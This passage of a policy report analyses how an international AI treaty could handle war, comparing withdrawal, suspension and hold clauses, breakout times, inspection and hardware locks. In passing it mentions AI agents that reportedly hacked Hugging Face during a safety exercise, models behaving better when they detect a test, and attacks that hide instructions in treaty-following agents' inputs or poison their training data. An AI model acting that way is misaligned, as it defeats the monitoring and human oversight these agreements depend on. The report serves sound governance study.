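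According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was operating and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The permanent ban, which has no condition for relaxing it, would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

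According to the summary, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy such a system. That wording may or may not cover the Pentagon, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government itself, and "entity" might or might not include it. A bill meant to stop a military race would need to define whether the ban applies to the government.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill by Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Neither bill needs a wartime escape clause as much as a treaty does, since Congress could repeal either in an emergency without asking another country.

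### Clauses that start, loosen, suspend and end duties

The table sorts the main clauses by how they affect a party's duties. It omits the defence exclusions, under which the duties never apply.

| Effect | Clause | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Pause on a model (Scholefield and colleagues) | Its risks are unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
| Starts | Giving up chips and chip-making equipment (MIRI) | The state gives notice of withdrawal | The departing state |
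| Loosens | Higher compute limit (Finke) | Agreed conditions on preparedness | A new organisation, under terms the parties accept |
| Loosens | Exception for a specific activity (MIRI) | The activity is safe | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
| Loosens | Lower safeguards (OpenAI, 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company |
| Suspends | Thirty-day change to a threshold, if upwards (MIRI) | Waiting poses a security risk | The head of the technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
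| Suspends | Waiver of senior review (US directive, 2023) | Urgent military need | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Ends | Withdrawal on twelve months' notice (MIRI) | Extraordinary events | The departing state |
| Ends | Withdrawal on four months' notice (Finke) | Extraordinary events | The departing state |
| Ends | Expiry after five years, or seven if extended (Finke) | No agreement on conditions for loosening | The parties |
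| Ends | Pause on advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | A regulator is operating and has set rules | The regulator, by setting the rules |
| Ends | Ban on new data centres (U.S. Senate) | Protective legislation is in place | Congress |

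## Does the nuclear reasoning carry over to frontier AI?

A government that wanted a wartime release from an AI agreement could borrow the American argument about the NPT, that a treaty meant to help avert nuclear war has failed once such a war begins. The argument was legally weak even in the 1960s, but it suited NATO's situation, because the bombs were already in place and the war NATO feared would have been hard to mistake for a smaller conflict. An AI agreement would have a different purpose, and its parties would more often be able to dispute whether a conflict was serious enough to release them.

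### What the agreement is for

MIRI wrote its draft mainly to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems become able to permanently disempower humanity and perhaps wipe it out. Loss of control would threaten the country that built the system as much as any other. War probably adds to the danger, because a government at war rushes, keeps more secrets and has fewer outsiders checking its work.

Nuclear weapons endanger the people who use them mostly through the enemy's retaliation. Once a general nuclear war has started, the enemy is already retaliating, so loading one more bomb onto an allied aircraft makes little difference to the user's safety. An AI system that escapes control endangers its maker even if the enemy does nothing. And when a war breaks out, the disaster that an AI safety agreement exists to prevent has not yet happened, so nobody can claim that the agreement has already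 failed.

This holds only if the parties signed for MIRI's reason. Finke says governments would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit, and the possible reasons include rogue AI, military AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment. Two governments could sign the same text for different reasons and discover this only in a war. If one of them mainly wanted to keep a rival from gaining a military lead, it could fairly say, once it was fighting that rival, that the agreement no longer served its purpose.

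The height of the ceiling also matters. MIRI chose a cautious ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much, and no catastrophe followed. An army could argue that one wartime run of that size would leave the agreement's purpose intact. This argument is reasonable for a single run with 2025 methods, but much less reasonable for an exemption with no upper limit, or after algorithms have improved for several more years.

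### Why a losing government might take the risk

Governments may value AI mainly for what it could do in a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine AI producing a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or sensors that reveal its nuclear submarines. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept at least a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

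MIRI sees the same temptation. It concedes that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what defeat would mean. Give survival without defeat a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and defeat a value D in between. The government expects to lose the war unless it trains a forbidden model. If it does, it loses control of the model with probability p. If it keeps control, the model saves it from defeat with probability s. Training is then worth the risk when

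(1 − p) × (s + (1 − s) × D) > D.

The table shows the highest risk of losing control that such a government would accept.

| Value of defeat (D) | Model averts defeat half the time (s = 0.5) | Model averts defeat one time in ten (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (losing a disputed island) | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 (losing much of the country) | 33% | 9% |
| 0.1 (destruction of the state) | 82% | 47% |

MIRI writes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government that applied this figure to its own model would take that risk to save the state, but not in a dispute over an island.

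There is a good argument that the United States and China would rarely be in the bottom row. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI able to match people at most tasks would not let a state safely conquer a well-armed nuclear power. If he is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from defeat, and a new model would do less to help it win. The same reasoning does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons. In the same collection, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation.

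The calculation leaves out everyone else. Neutral countries would bear the risk of extinction and gain nothing from the rescue, so they would have reason to object even if the government at war had judged its own interests correctly.

### Which wars would count

A general nuclear war has never happened, and nobody could overlook one. The American declaration had a less exact trigger, a decision to go to war, but it was still meant for one enormous conflict. The parties to an AI agreement would be more likely to confront each other in a blockade, a proxy war or a series of cyberattacks.

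Frequency matters because MIRI expects its agreement to last for decades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a general war has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking out each year, and that some armed conflict involving a party has a 20 per cent chance. Over twenty years, the chance that the trigger occurs at least once is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10 per cent

for the general war and

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99 per cent

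for the armed conflict. An agreement with the broader trigger would almost certainly release somebody.

It may also be unclear which country has been attacked. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had deliberately targeted the company's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. This could be seen as an armed attack on Bahrain, where the buildings stood, or on the United States, whose company owned them. If both countries had belonged to an AI agreement that released the victims of an armed attack from their obligations, they could have disagreed about which of them had been attacked without either being clearly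 wrong.

Cyberattacks are harder still, because a state can often hide its part in them, as Mueller points out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which gives saboteurs cover. A government that wanted to be free of the agreement could use the same uncertainty to blame a disappointing run on sabotage that never took place, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim.

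An accident could also trigger a wartime escape clause. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise were not acting for any government. If similar agents got into another country's power grid, that country might well report an attack by the United States. The clause could then release a party from an agreement meant to prevent such losses of control.

### How Finke arrives at four months

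Nuclear breakout times varied widely. India or Australia would have needed years to build a bomb, but a NATO ally hosting American weapons needed only an American guard to enter a code. A state with large data centres and a legal limit on training is closer to the NATO ally because it already has the hardware, but it may be able to exceed the limit without another country's help.

Finke bases his proposed notice period on a rival more like India. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been well behind, has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, and is starting to build a data centre to house them. He takes the limit to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four months.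 A member that gave four months' notice on the day construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training.

In this scenario, a member can safely wait four months at most, so the notice period must not exceed the rival's breakout time. Finke warns that the figure would have to change if construction became faster, or if members could predict or prevent an outsider's build-up.

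Now suppose the rival is another member whose data centres are already full of chips used to answer customers' questions, so it has nothing to build. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the realistic rate from the first section, the time for a run in seconds is its size in FLOP divided by that rate and by the number of chips.

| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
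| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI's limit on post-training) | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit on training) | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 9.5 months |

By Finke's logic, the notice period between two members with 100,000 chips each should be no more than a month, even for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A member that waited out Finke's four-month notice period would finish four months behind a rival that started immediately. A cluster of about 240 H100s, worth some $7.5 million at 2025 prices, could complete a run forbidden under MIRI's much lower ceiling within those four months.

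These times cover only the computation. Engineers would also have to prepare data, test their code and correct the model's faults, and a country that had respected the ceiling for years would have few people with recent practice. Breakout might therefore take months, unless the country had kept a team and a plan ready. It would also depend on the form of the limit. A government could end a legal ban with an order, but removing a software lock from chips it owned might take anywhere from an hour to a year.

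A party could quickly reverse a limit on how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI companies, gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to making AI more capable from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. The cap makes sense as a stopgap, but the company would keep its chips and could switch them back if its government ordered it to.

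MIRI acknowledges the problem and estimates that if states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Its draft nonetheless lets states keep the chips and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the limits, both of which would be damaged by a war between the leading members.

### Better algorithms shorten the time further

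MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29 days to train now would take under 10 days next year and about 3 the year after. A wartime release from the agreement would presumably also free the researchers whose work the draft restricts.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on 4 December that suggest compute is an even looser guide. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records, and credits this to better algorithms. The last row of the table is therefore an upper estimate for most of this year's Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish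 said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

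A state in a hurry might not need to train a new model, because further training of an existing one can evidently add a good deal of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models first learn to predict text, in pretraining, and then learn to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

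AI is also speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines as twice the fastest rate that researchers sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, based on an investigation by her colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic says only that it may do so imminently. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would improve ninefold each year instead of threefold. The evidence is mixed, however. METR also estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times faster this year than between 2022 and 2025, but the models' measured capabilities have not accelerated to match.

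A notice period based on today's training times could be far too long within two years. Nuclear negotiators had this problem to a much lesser degree, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year.

### What war does to inspection

Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. A government at war would be very unlikely to let enemy officials stay in its data centres. It would also regret having let them in, because they would know which buildings to bomb. The draft gathers all large clusters into monitored facilities, so the other side would have a list of targets before the war started.

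The strikes in the Gulf show that this is a practical worry. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of an Iranian strategy of responding to military force by inflicting economic harm. Haranas reports that, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long.

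A government under attack would more likely move its chips, hide them or spread them over many small sites, any of which would also defeat the monitoring. An analyst who lost track of 50,000 chips could not tell whether their owner was protecting them from missiles or preparing a forbidden training run.

Some of MIRI's methods would still work from outside, including satellite pictures, estimates of electricity use and spying. They might show that a large data centre was running, but not what it was being used for. Interviews with researchers would stop, and a whistleblower who contacted the enemy would be committing treason. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control even in peacetime, because its civilian and military uses look alike and close inspection would expose secrets. Those secrets would matter more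 in a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one complied, an idea they call speculative. Each enemy would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector, because it could not visit to check.

Advances in algorithms make the problem worse. Radar Digital reports that because FLOP has become a poorer measure, Anthropic proposes to assess what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. These assessments would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but they depend on access that a war would end almost at once.

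Wartime attacks on data centres would slow breakout by reducing the capacity to train models. But a government that expected to lose its remaining data centres might decide to use them while it could.

### When enforcement starts the war

Unlike the NPT, MIRI's draft authorises attacks on a violator after other measures have failed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks with or without a treaty. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The threats would escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that states will break any treaty that lacks the threat of force.

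If either arrangement included a wartime release, an attack meant to enforce the ceiling would free the violator from it. Suppose countries A and B belong to an agreement whose duties stop in an armed conflict. A secretly begins a training run above the ceiling. B finds out, protests without result and bombs A's largest data centre. The two countries are now in an armed conflict, so A's duties stop and it can lawfully continue the run at its other sites.

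How much this matters depends on how many of A's chips the strike destroyed. If A had 100,000 H100s and B destroyed 90 per cent of them, the remaining 10,000 could still complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month.

B could exploit the loop as well. It might claim to suspect A, carry out a small strike and declare itself released. Under a broad AI clause, a cyberattack on a cooling system might be enough.

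The promise in MIRI's draft not to treat protective actions as aggression does not solve the problem, because an armed conflict can exist whether or not anyone calls it aggression. The general rule that an aggressor may not benefit from its own war would not solve it either, since A and B would each call the other the aggressor.

The loop may operate less often than this suggests. Mueller argues that the obvious damage from a major war usually deters great powers from fighting one, and that China might prefer to copy American advances rather than sabotage them. Covert sabotage, which is more likely than bombing, would also be an awkward trigger, because A could invoke it only by revealing that it had a forbidden project worth sabotaging.

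A release would also leave the threat of sabotage in place. If A had stayed below the ceiling for fear of attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, exceeding it would be no safer after the release than before. The release matters more in Finke's scenario, where nobody can switch off anyone else's chips and the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that could point to a wartime clause would damage its reputation much less by exceeding the ceiling.

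Even a clause that excluded enforcement from its trigger would be hard to apply in a larger war. Mueller expects that in a conflict over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or weaken its economy. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre could be meant to enforce the ceiling, to help win the war, or both. Under MIRI's draft, a Council would have to decide which it was, and the attacker and its target could each veto the decision.

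## How could an AI agreement provide for war, and what would each design do?

An AI agreement could handle war in five main ways. It could leave war out of the text, release the parties from all their obligations, rely on an ordinary right to withdraw, keep the parties bound, or release them from only some obligations. No published proposal compares these options, so the sample wording and the predictions about how governments would behave are this report's own. Where a judgement comes from elsewhere, the report names the source.

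Each design below belongs to an agreement like MIRI's, with a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and inspectors in the large data centres.

### Five designs

Under *silence*, the agreement would have no article on war or withdrawal, so the parties would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Its duration clause would be a sentence also in MIRI's draft: "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration."

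*Full release* copies the naval treaties: "A Party engaged in a war that in its opinion affects its security may suspend all its obligations by notifying the other Parties, who may then suspend theirs. All obligations resume when hostilities end."

*Ordinary withdrawal* combines the formula of the nuclear treaties with the notice period Finke recommends: "A Party may withdraw on four months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of this Agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests."

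A *hold in war* clause, modeled on the landmine ban, could read: "This Agreement applies in peace and in war. A Party may withdraw on four months' notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until that conflict ends."

*Partial suspension* has the fewest precedents. Such a clause could read: "A Party that suffers an armed attack may use any AI model it lawfully held on that day for military purposes, without notice or approval, until hostilities end. The limits on training, and the monitoring that verifies them, continue to apply." How much this would newly permit depends on the rest of the agreement. MIRI's draft already lets armed forces run existing models, so the clause would mainly have to lift the duty to switch off chips that inspectors can no longer check. But that duty also helps enforce the limits on training, so partial suspension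 needs some form of monitoring that can continue during a war.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Duties released | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None in the text; self-defence, breach or changed circumstances under general law | Each state, though others may object | Those that general law lets it suspend | Duties resume when the legal ground ends |
| Full release | A war affecting the party's security | The party | All | Automatic when hostilities end |
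| Ordinary withdrawal | Extraordinary events | The party | All, after four months | None, unless the state rejoins |
| Hold in war | None | Nobody | None while the war lasts | Not needed |
| Partial suspension | An armed attack on the party | The party | Restrictions on using existing models | Automatic when hostilities end |

### Limits that could narrow a release

Drafters could exclude enforcement from the trigger, so that a strike on a violator did not free the violator from the ceiling: "Action under Article XII, and any armed response to it, is not a war or an armed attack for the purposes of this Article." Someone would still have to decide whether a strike was lawful enforcement. Under MIRI's draft, the Council could punish a party that misused its right to act, for example by making it give up AI hardware, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block the finding of misuse.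 A quicker test would presume that a strike was lawful if the attacker publicly named its targets within a day and hit only AI facilities. This test would not work for covert sabotage, because a saboteur would not name its targets.

Another limit would require other countries to confirm the release: "A suspension lapses after fourteen days unless two-thirds of the Parties outside the conflict confirm that its conditions are met." A fortnight may sound short, but at the realistic rate used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could perform

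100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 1,209,600 seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

in that time, 48 times MIRI's ceiling. Confirmation would therefore have to come before any release from the training limits. It could safely come after a release that only let a party use models it already had, since the party could stop using them if the vote went against it. The rule also needs enough members who are not fighting. MIRI's Council would have none in a war between the United States and China, its only two initial members.

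The parties could also agree to restore the limits early: "All limits resume on the day of a ceasefire, and each Party shall delete any model that it trained beyond them." The limits would be easy to restore, at least on paper, but deletion would be much harder to enforce, because a government could keep a copy on a few disks and nobody could prove that it had not. Its engineers would also remember what they had learned. These problems arise only if the wartime release covers training, so a partial suspension that keeps the training limits would avoid them unless a party cheated.

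### War between the United States and China

Suppose a crisis over Taiwan builds for six months and then becomes a war.

If the agreement did not mention war, each warring government would claim self-defence and call the other the aggressor, and neither would know whether the other still considered itself bound. Both would hedge during the crisis by keeping a training team together and a large run planned. The government more willing to act on a disputed legal claim would gain an advantage. The confusion would also harm neutral members, who could not tell whether the limits they were still respecting applied to anyone else.

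Full release would settle the legal question on the first day of the war. The side with more working chips and a better-prepared team would gain. At first that would probably be the United States, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China would know this in advance, so it would have a reason to start a forbidden run during the crisis or plan strikes on American data centres for the opening hours of the war. Both sides would move chips out of range and test their code on permitted runs. The ceiling would then disappear just when both governments were in the greatest hurry, which makes this the worst design for preventing a loss of control.

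With ordinary withdrawal, the first country to give notice would have an advantage, because its four-month notice period would end first. If China gave notice in the first month of the crisis, it would be free of the agreement about a month before the fighting began. The United States would presumably give notice within days of China, so the agreement would probably end before the war did. If neither gave notice before the fighting began, both would remain bound on paper for at least the first four months of the war. By then the inspectors would have gone home, and either side could have finished a large forbidden training run.

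A hold would create even more pressure to give notice early, since a government that waited too long could not leave. If both sides stayed in, the side winning with its other weapons would gain, because the loser could not lawfully gamble on a new model. Neutral countries would also gain, because they would otherwise share the risk of that gamble. But a government that expected to be destroyed might well take the risk anyway, and it would care little about breaking a treaty.

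Partial suspension would let both sides make full military use of their existing models, which would again favour the United States if its models were better and it had more chips to run them on. During the crisis, each side would train as many specialised military models as the ceiling allowed, because the suspension would cover only models it held on the day of the attack. Each side would have less reason to prepare a forbidden run than under full release, since the run would still be forbidden in wartime, and less reason to leave early than under a hold, since staying would restrict it less.

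Whether the ceiling held would depend on who could still check it. Checking would be difficult even with some access, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers to be scored, which looks a lot like ordinary use from outside.

### A limited war

Now suppose the United States is fighting a regional power that has no frontier AI, while China stays out.

An agreement that doesn't mention war works best in this case. Under the general law it would probably stay in force, the war gives the United States little reason to break the ceiling, and neither AI power would need to do much beforehand. The main danger is that an American government might claim a right to suspend the agreement in self-defence, and China would have to decide whether to treat this as a violation.

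A clause that fully released a party at war would do the most damage, because the United States could free itself from the agreement over a war that had nothing to do with AI. China could then free itself too, much as the United States left the naval limits in 1939 while still neutral. Whenever the United States came close to any war, China would therefore have to prepare for the agreement to end. Limiting the clause to wars between parties would remove this problem.

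A right to withdraw would be safer. The United States would have to explain how the war related to AI, and if it withdrew anyway, China would have four months to respond.

In this case, a hold would stop the United States from leaving while it was at war with anyone, but China, which was at peace, could leave on four months' notice. A country that is often at war would have much less freedom to leave than one that rarely is, and would probably refuse to sign. Drafters could again limit the rule to wars between parties, but a state could then withdraw while fighting a country outside the agreement.

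Under partial suspension, the United States could use its existing models freely if the regional power had attacked it, but not if the United States had started the war. It would gain on the battlefield, and China would keep its assurance about training. Monitoring would have a fair chance of continuing because the inspectors would come from a neutral country. The Pentagon would still worry that the inspectors might pass what they saw to the enemy, so in the months before the war it would try to move military work to sites with automated monitoring.

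### An outsider close to the frontier

In the last case there is no war. A country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and is building a data centre for them. Finke uses this scenario to set his notice period. MIRI estimates that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

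An agreement that didn't mention war would favour a non-member, because members would have no agreed way to raise its ceiling in response. They would put pressure on the non-member's chip suppliers while quietly preparing to break the agreement.

Full release would be no more useful, because nobody is at war. It might even encourage a member to start a war, since a small strike on the outsider's data centre could free every member from the ceiling unless the drafters had excluded enforcement actions.

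Ordinary withdrawal fits this case best, because a member that gave notice at once would be free in time to keep its lead. The outsider would gain some bargaining power, since it could offer to stop building in return for concessions. But withdrawal frees the departing member completely. If the United States left to stay ahead of the outsider, China would have to leave to keep up with the United States, and the two would be racing each other again.

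Under a hold, members could withdraw as usual in peacetime. But a member that bombed the outsider's data centre might then be in an armed conflict and unable to leave, so it would have to choose early between attacking and withdrawing.

Partial suspension would do nothing, since nobody has attacked a member. An agreement that relied on partial suspension would need a separate rule for outsiders, perhaps like the escalator clause of 1936.

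### Chips that need a rival's key

In all three cases so far, a government could break the ceiling by giving an order, but technology could make that harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new AI chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential operation and works only while it has an up-to-date licence.

To renew the licence, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to an allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the circuit stops when none is left. To escape the system, an owner would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up only about 0.5 per cent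 of the area of an H100.

A group of countries could be the authoriser. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which the chips for a frontier training run start working only after every party has approved the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls expiring licences a "pause button" for hardware already in use, and warns that someone might forge the licences.

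Such a system's effect in a war would depend on how many signatures a chip needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several arrangements.

| Signatures needed | What happens in a war between two keyholders |
|---|---|
| Every keyholder's, to keep a chip running | Each side can shut down the other's chips once their licences expire |
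| Any one keyholder's, to keep a chip running | Each side licenses its own chips, and the keys restrain nobody |
| Every keyholder's to change the rules, but any one's to extend them | Both sides' chips keep running under the old rules, including the ceiling |

Aarne and Petrie say little about war between keyholders, so the wartime effects given here are inferences from these arrangements. The last arrangement suits a hold or a partial suspension best, because neither enemy could turn off the other's computers or release itself from the training limit. For a full release, the keyholders would need to give unlocking codes to neutral countries in advance. Otherwise a government might have a legal right to exceed the limit but no technical means of doing so.

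Aarne and Petrie also suggest separating chips used for research from those that run finished models. A rival's veto would apply only to the research chips. When their licences ran out, the chips running finished models would fall back on a basic set of rules, and they could always run models that the parties had already approved. This is very close to partial suspension built into hardware, but Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very difficult to build in early versions.

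War would strain any of these systems. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a cut cable does not stop the chips, and that in an emergency someone could send new ones by satellite or carry them on a storage device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also notes that a chip could receive its licence from a physical drive without ever connecting to the internet. But a licence that outlasts a communications failure would also leave enough time for a forbidden run. To prevent this, the chips would also have to check what kind of work they were doing, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which would give each chip a separate processor and a tamper-proof case.

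Power cuts are also a problem, because in Petrie's design the allowance starts at zero each time a chip is switched on. An enemy who knocked out a data centre's electricity for an hour could leave it waiting for new licences. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorisers' keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in many places, which would reduce that risk but give spies more opportunities to find a copy.

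### Would any state accept this?

The obvious objection is that no state would let a rival control its computing in wartime. NATO allies accepted a foreign lock when they hosted bombs that only Americans could unlock, but they were getting access to a weapon they did not have, from a country that had promised to defend them. The United States and China would each be locking their own chips and giving a key to the country they were most likely to fight.

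The objection is nearly decisive against an arrangement in which every keyholder must sign to keep the chips running. Hospitals, banks and air defences might depend on those chips, and an enemy with a key could shut them all down by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else's, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

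The objection that a rival would hold an off-switch is weaker if any one keyholder can extend the existing rules, because the rival could then only refuse a change. That power would still be hard to accept, because a state losing a war might badly want the change, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. They also warn that built-in limits could be unacceptable merely because one side might escape the rules first.

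For this reason they lean towards agreements that only verify compliance and leave each state physically able to stop complying. If one side cheats, the other can respond at once, whereas a state with locked chips might need months to free them. In their model, mutual restraint has a value of 1 and winning an AI race is worth U. The first to cheat wins with probability q, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability p. Cheating does not pay if

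U × q × (1 − p) ≤ 1.

With U at 1.5 and q at 75 per cent, leaders would have to believe that p was at least 11 per cent to prefer restraint, a figure Aarne and Petrie round to 10. They do not apply the model to war. If a war raised U to 3, making winning worth three times as much as continued restraint, the required p would rise to 56 per cent. Few governments are that pessimistic about AI, so a state that could get round its locks probably would.

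How quickly it could do so is uncertain. Petrie designed the circuits mainly to resist a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a government working openly on its own chips as the hardest case. A government that makes chips could also start producing unlocked ones, though this would take time and might be visible. The design is for future chips, so the millions already in data centres would have to rely on software locks, which are weaker, or on closer inspection. At best, then, the locks would lengthen a breakout from days to months, which could still matter a great deal in a short war.

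### Agents that refuse to breach the treaty

A different commitment would restrain the AI systems a government uses for its work, rather than its chips. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. These agents would obey their government unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, they would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the chance of a breach. They would refuse if that chance was above an agreed level.

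The proposal suggests a ban on automating AI research as one rule agents could follow. This could slow a wartime breakout. If a country's laboratories depended on agents to write code and run experiments, and the agents would not help with a forbidden run, human engineers would have to do the work.

In war, the agent's behaviour would depend on the clause. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when a treaty should allow withdrawal or exemptions, saying only that agents could handle them if it was clear which version of the treaty bound their state. Some of the five designs seem much clearer than others. Ordinary withdrawal is easy to apply because the agent needs only the date of the notice. Full release is nearly as easy if the government alone decides, since the agent would accept a valid notification and stop refusing. A hold requires no judgement about training because the ceiling never lapses.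 Under partial suspension, the agent would have to decide whether an armed attack had occurred and whether a job counted as use or training.

An agreement that doesn't mention war would be the hardest for the agent to follow, because the agent would have to work out from the general law of treaties whether its government could suspend the agreement in self-defence. Human lawyers disagree on that question. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents may offer strained interpretations, or assume unlikely facts, when these favour the government they serve. An agent that learned about the war only from its own government's reports would probably conclude that its government was the victim.

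The proposal's remedies are a long, detailed text, possibly with automatic triggers and rules for individual military bases, and a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also usefully decide hypothetical cases in peacetime, such as whether a blockade or a cyberattack on a power grid counts as an armed attack. It might not be able to meet once a war began.

No rival would hold a key to these agents, which makes them easier to accept than locked chips. But an army would be reluctant to depend on an agent that might refuse an order during a battle. An enemy could also try to trigger a refusal. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads, or plant false texts in its training data. In a war, a forged ceasefire notice might make an agent stop working.

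The larger weakness is that a government could replace the agents. It might show inspectors a treaty-following version and keep an unrestricted copy in a hidden data centre. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking that nobody has altered an approved model, or requiring every agent to connect to a certified server that audits its legal reasoning. A government at war would be unlikely to leave its agents connected to a server that its enemy had helped to certify. Some models behave better when they detect a test, so even an honest government might not know whether its agents would refuse to break the treaty in real use. *Treaty-Following AI* judged the agents of its time too unreliable for the scheme. Agents have improved quickly since then, but better legal reasoning would not stop a government from replacing them with unrestricted ones.
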